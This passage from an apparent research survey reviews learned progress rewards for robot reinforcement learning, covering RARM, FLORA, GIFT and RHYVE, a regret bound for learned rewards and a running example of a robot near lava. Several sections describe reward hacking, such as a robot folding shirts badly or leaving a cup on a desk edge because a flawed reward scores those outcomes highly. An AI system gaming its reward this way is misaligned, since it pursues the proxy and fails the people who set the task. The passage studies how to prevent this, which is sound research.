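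However, the success term also comes from the model, and becomes 1 once estimated progress reaches 0.95. If the model gives a badly folded shirt 0.96, the best policy under this reward may be to fold shirts badly, and the shaping will not change that. In a test on 180 recorded runs, the model classified 93 per cent of outcomes correctly, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.

Across eight physical tasks, the method reached an average success rate of 95 per cent after about 150 attempts, or roughly an hour of practice. It used one demonstration per task to adapt the reward model. Reinforcement learning with only a success signal reached 68 per cent, and imitating 50 demonstrations reached 10 per cent. In simulation, the two reinforcement-learning methods reached 81 and 80 per cent, although the progress reward needed fewer attempts.

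### Withholding reward when the match is poor

A progress reward can do harm if it gives high scores to failures that look like success. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this in *RARM* by giving no reward when the robot's progress is uncertain. They trained a model on ordinary videos to compare short clips of movement. For a new task, a person provides one successful demonstration, and the system finds the part that best matches the robot's last few frames. The robot earns a point only if the match is good enough and lies further along the demonstration than any earlier match, so it cannot collect points by repeating the same movement.

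The researchers used this reward to improve a general-purpose robot policy on four physical tasks. They compared it with a plain success signal and with RoboMeter, another learned progress reward. After 90 practice runs with each reward, the robots achieved the following numbers of successes in 30 attempts:

| Task | Before practice | Success signal | RoboMeter | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 10 | 23 | 20 | 29 |
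| Pick up an eraser | 5 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| Pass an object between arms | 2 | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 2 | 7 | 9 | 25 |

On the passing task, RoboMeter's more frequent feedback was worse than a yes or no at the end. Yang and colleagues compared one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. For each model, they gave an attempt one point whenever the model's estimate of progress reached a new high. The failed attempt earned 88 per cent as much as the successful one under RoboMeter, 84 per cent under Robo-Dopamine's model and 50 per cent under RARM. Without RARM's confidence threshold, the failed attempt earned nearly twice as much as the successful one. This is only one pair of runs, but it shows how a progress reward can reinforce failed attempts.

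RARM may miss details that a camera cannot easily capture, such as how firmly the robot grips an object. It also works less well on repetitive tasks, where the same view can appear at several stages. Since it measures progress against one demonstration, it may not recognise a very different way of doing the task.

### Rewards that survive a change of scene

*Beyond Pixels* presents FLORA, a system designed to make rewards independent of how the scene looks. It tracks points on the gripper and the objects in five demonstrations, and measures the points' positions relative to the objects. A language model then writes a short program that turns these movements into a progress estimate. An optimiser tunes the numbers in the program so that progress rises steadily during the demonstrations and the stages come in the right order. The language model then uses the results to revise the program.

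FLORA uses the program's output as a potential, but adds a second potential for milestones. Under ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts an object and drops it at the last moment receives nearly the same total reward as one that never picked it up. The milestones give lasting credit for the highest progress reached, without changing which policy is best.

After 20 minutes of practice, a physical robot arm using FLORA opened a box and inserted a peg in all 20 attempts at each task. With the best rival reward, it opened the box 8 times and inserted the peg 5 times. Unscrewing a light bulb was harder. The arm succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts after an hour of practice with FLORA, and never with the rival rewards. The researchers then reused the box-opening reward with the box in new positions, with different boxes, and with the camera turned by almost 45 degrees. After another 30 minutes of training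 in each case, the robot succeeded in 15 to 20 of 20 attempts.

This is progress on one part of the open-world problem, since the designer doesn't need a new reward whenever the scene looks different. It does not help when the scene contains something new that matters. For example, a program that measures the angle of a lid does not account for a glass standing on top of it. Shaping cannot correct a success signal that ignores the glass, although the paper says its reward eliminates reward hacking by construction.

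### Why can an accurate reward model produce a bad policy?

FLORA's designers also tried replacing the program with a neural network. On successful runs, the network's estimate of progress had a correlation of 0.99 with time, compared with 0.97 for the program. But when they added failed runs and compared each method's ranking with the simulator's, the network's correlation was 0.60 and the program's was 0.80. The network had been trained only on successes, so it had little basis for scoring failures.

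The general problem is that average error depends on which situations are in the test data, while a robot chooses which situations to visit. Suppose a learned reward has an average error of ε on its test data. For any policy π, let C(π) be the largest ratio between how often the policy visits a situation and how often that situation appears in the data. Then

regret per step ≤ ε × (C(π̂) + C(π*))

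where π̂ is the best policy under the learned reward and π* is the best policy under the true one. The learned reward can overrate π̂ by at most ε × C(π̂) and underrate π* by at most ε × C(π*). The robot prefers π̂ only if these errors together cover the true difference between the policies.

For example, suppose one test image in 1,000 shows a cup balanced on the edge of a desk. The learned reward assigns this situation a reward of 1 when the true reward is 0, and is correct everywhere else, so its average error is 0.001. A policy that keeps the cup on the edge earns 1 per step under the learned reward. If the best policy that delivers the cup properly earns 0.9, the robot will keep the cup on the edge and get a true reward of 0 instead of 0.9, a loss 900 times the average error.

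A very accurate reward model can still give a useful guarantee if its data cover everything the robot might do. If every situation makes up at least a thousandth of the data, an average error of one millionth limits the regret to 0.002 per step. But if a situation is missing from the data, C can be infinite, and then the bound gives no guarantee. Lava is missing from Rob's data, so even a perfect test score on grass and dirt would offer no protection there. The same kind of gap may help explain why Bakshi and Bose's planners did worse the harder they searched.

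### Inferring the intent behind a demonstration

A robot might cope better with new objects if it knew why a person had handled the old ones in a certain way. In *GIFT*, the robot first learns a reward from demonstrations by maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, then uses a language model to apply that reward to new objects:

1. The language model, GPT-4o, receives the person's demonstrations and some less desirable trajectories from the same scenes, such as the shortest path. Both consist of measurements with a description of what each one means.
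2. The model summarises the difference as an intent, such as "pack art supplies".
3. In a new scene, it decides whether each object is relevant to that intent. It matches relevant objects to ones from the demonstrations and labels the rest as distractors.
4. The robot scores its possible movements with the original reward, as if each new object were the one it matched.

If a person demonstrated packing a paintbrush, the robot can treat modelling clay like the paintbrush and pack it too. Methods that compare images tend to choose a broomstick instead, while those that compare words may choose a toothbrush.

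The researchers tested GIFT on four simulated tabletop tasks with more than 50 new objects. They measured how often the learned reward picked the trajectory in a pair that a person would prefer. GIFT beat the next best method by 20 per cent on packing a bag and storing things in a drawer, and by 7 per cent on carrying a mug and sweeping up a spill. With demonstrations on a physical arm, its reward correctly favoured packing modelling clay and storing a phone among the valuables.

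The method fails if the language model infers an intent that is too narrow or too broad. When the model matched objects without first inferring an intent, it did worse because it often missed relevant objects. The experiments gave the model written descriptions of the objects, so they did not test what happens when a camera misidentifies one. The paper also proves a limit on the error from matching, but the proof assumes that objects that are similar under the inferred intent deserve similar rewards. That assumption fails if the language model wrongly treats two objects as equivalent.

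GIFT would not reliably keep Rob out of the lava. Suppose Rob has learned weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass from Alice's driving. The language model can probably identify lava as dangerous, but it can only match lava to something from the demonstrations or label it a distractor. If it matches lava to grass, the shortcut with one step on dirt and one on lava scores −4, while the five-step detour on dirt scores −5. Rob takes the shortcut because no terrain in the demonstrations was bad enough to stand in for lava.

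### Where general-purpose robot policies get their objectives

Many recent general-purpose policies start without a reward function. They are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and produce movements. Yang and colleagues note that many of these models learn by imitation. They are trained to reproduce the movements in demonstrations, and the instruction specifies the task.

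Imitation can capture requirements that nobody wrote down. If the demonstrators always moved carefully around vases, the model may learn to do the same. But small errors can take the robot into situations that the demonstrations rarely covered, where it has no good example to follow. In Yang and colleagues' physical experiments, the model π0 folded clothes successfully in only 2 of 30 attempts before further training.

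Reinforcement learning can correct such errors, but it needs a reward. Yang and colleagues and Tan and colleagues both used learned progress rewards to improve policies first trained by imitation. The objective then has several sources: the demonstrations show how people behave, the instruction identifies the task, and the learned reward determines which new behaviour to reinforce. As training continues, the reward can weaken the careful habits the robot copied. In the physical RARM experiments, the robot learned only to adjust the random input from which π0 generates its movements, which may help keep its behaviour close to the demonstrations.

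### Do these systems remain uncertain about what people want?

Language and vision models can now do much of the work of writing and tuning a reward when a task has a reliable test of success. For nuanced tasks, they mostly replace a hand-written reward with another proxy, such as an instruction, a demonstration or a model's judgement of a video. These proxies may be much better, but a robot that treats them as the true objective can still go wrong in the same way as with a hand-written reward.

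Some of these systems do represent uncertainty, but usually about something else. In *RHYVE*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) treat rewards from a language model as hypotheses, which sounds similar to inverse reward design, but they compare the rewards by briefly training a copy of a partly trained robot on each one. Comparisons made early in training were unreliable because the robot was not yet skilled enough for the differences to show.

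On the cabinet task, Wu and colleagues started with a reward full of hints and later switched to one closer to the real goal. This gave a final success rate of 16 per cent, compared with 2 per cent when they used the second reward throughout. However, they judged every comparison by a fixed measure of success. The hypotheses concerned which reward would train the robot best, and the researchers never questioned whether the measure captured what people wanted.

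Robo-Dopamine and RARM can both account for uncertainty about the robot's progress. Robo-Dopamine can optionally compare progress estimates made from the start and from the goal. These tend to disagree in unfamiliar scenes, and when they do, it gives new estimates less weight. RARM withholds points when it finds no good match. Neither adjustment makes the robot avoid the unfamiliar situation. If Rob crossed lava, it might miss a few points on the way, but it could start earning again as soon as the view matched the demonstration on the other side. A risk-averse planner would count the possible harm from the lava itself.

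GIFT should represent uncertainty about the person's intent, but it commits to one interpretation. Suppose someone demonstrates packing a metal paintbrush. They may want to pack art supplies, which would include a wooden pencil, or metal objects, which would include a screwdriver. A robot that kept both possibilities could ask which to pack. GIFT runs the matching step ten times and uses the most common answer, which discards any disagreement between the runs. It suggests measuring uncertainty and asking the user as future work.

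Inverse reward design could use the searches these systems already run, because they supply the alternatives it needs to interpret a designer's choice. A search like Eureka's produces up to 400 rewards and a trained robot for each reward whose code runs. If Alice watched a selection of these robots and picked the best, Rob could treat her choice as evidence about the true reward and the rejected robots as the alternatives. Rob would still learn nothing about lava unless the simulator contained some.
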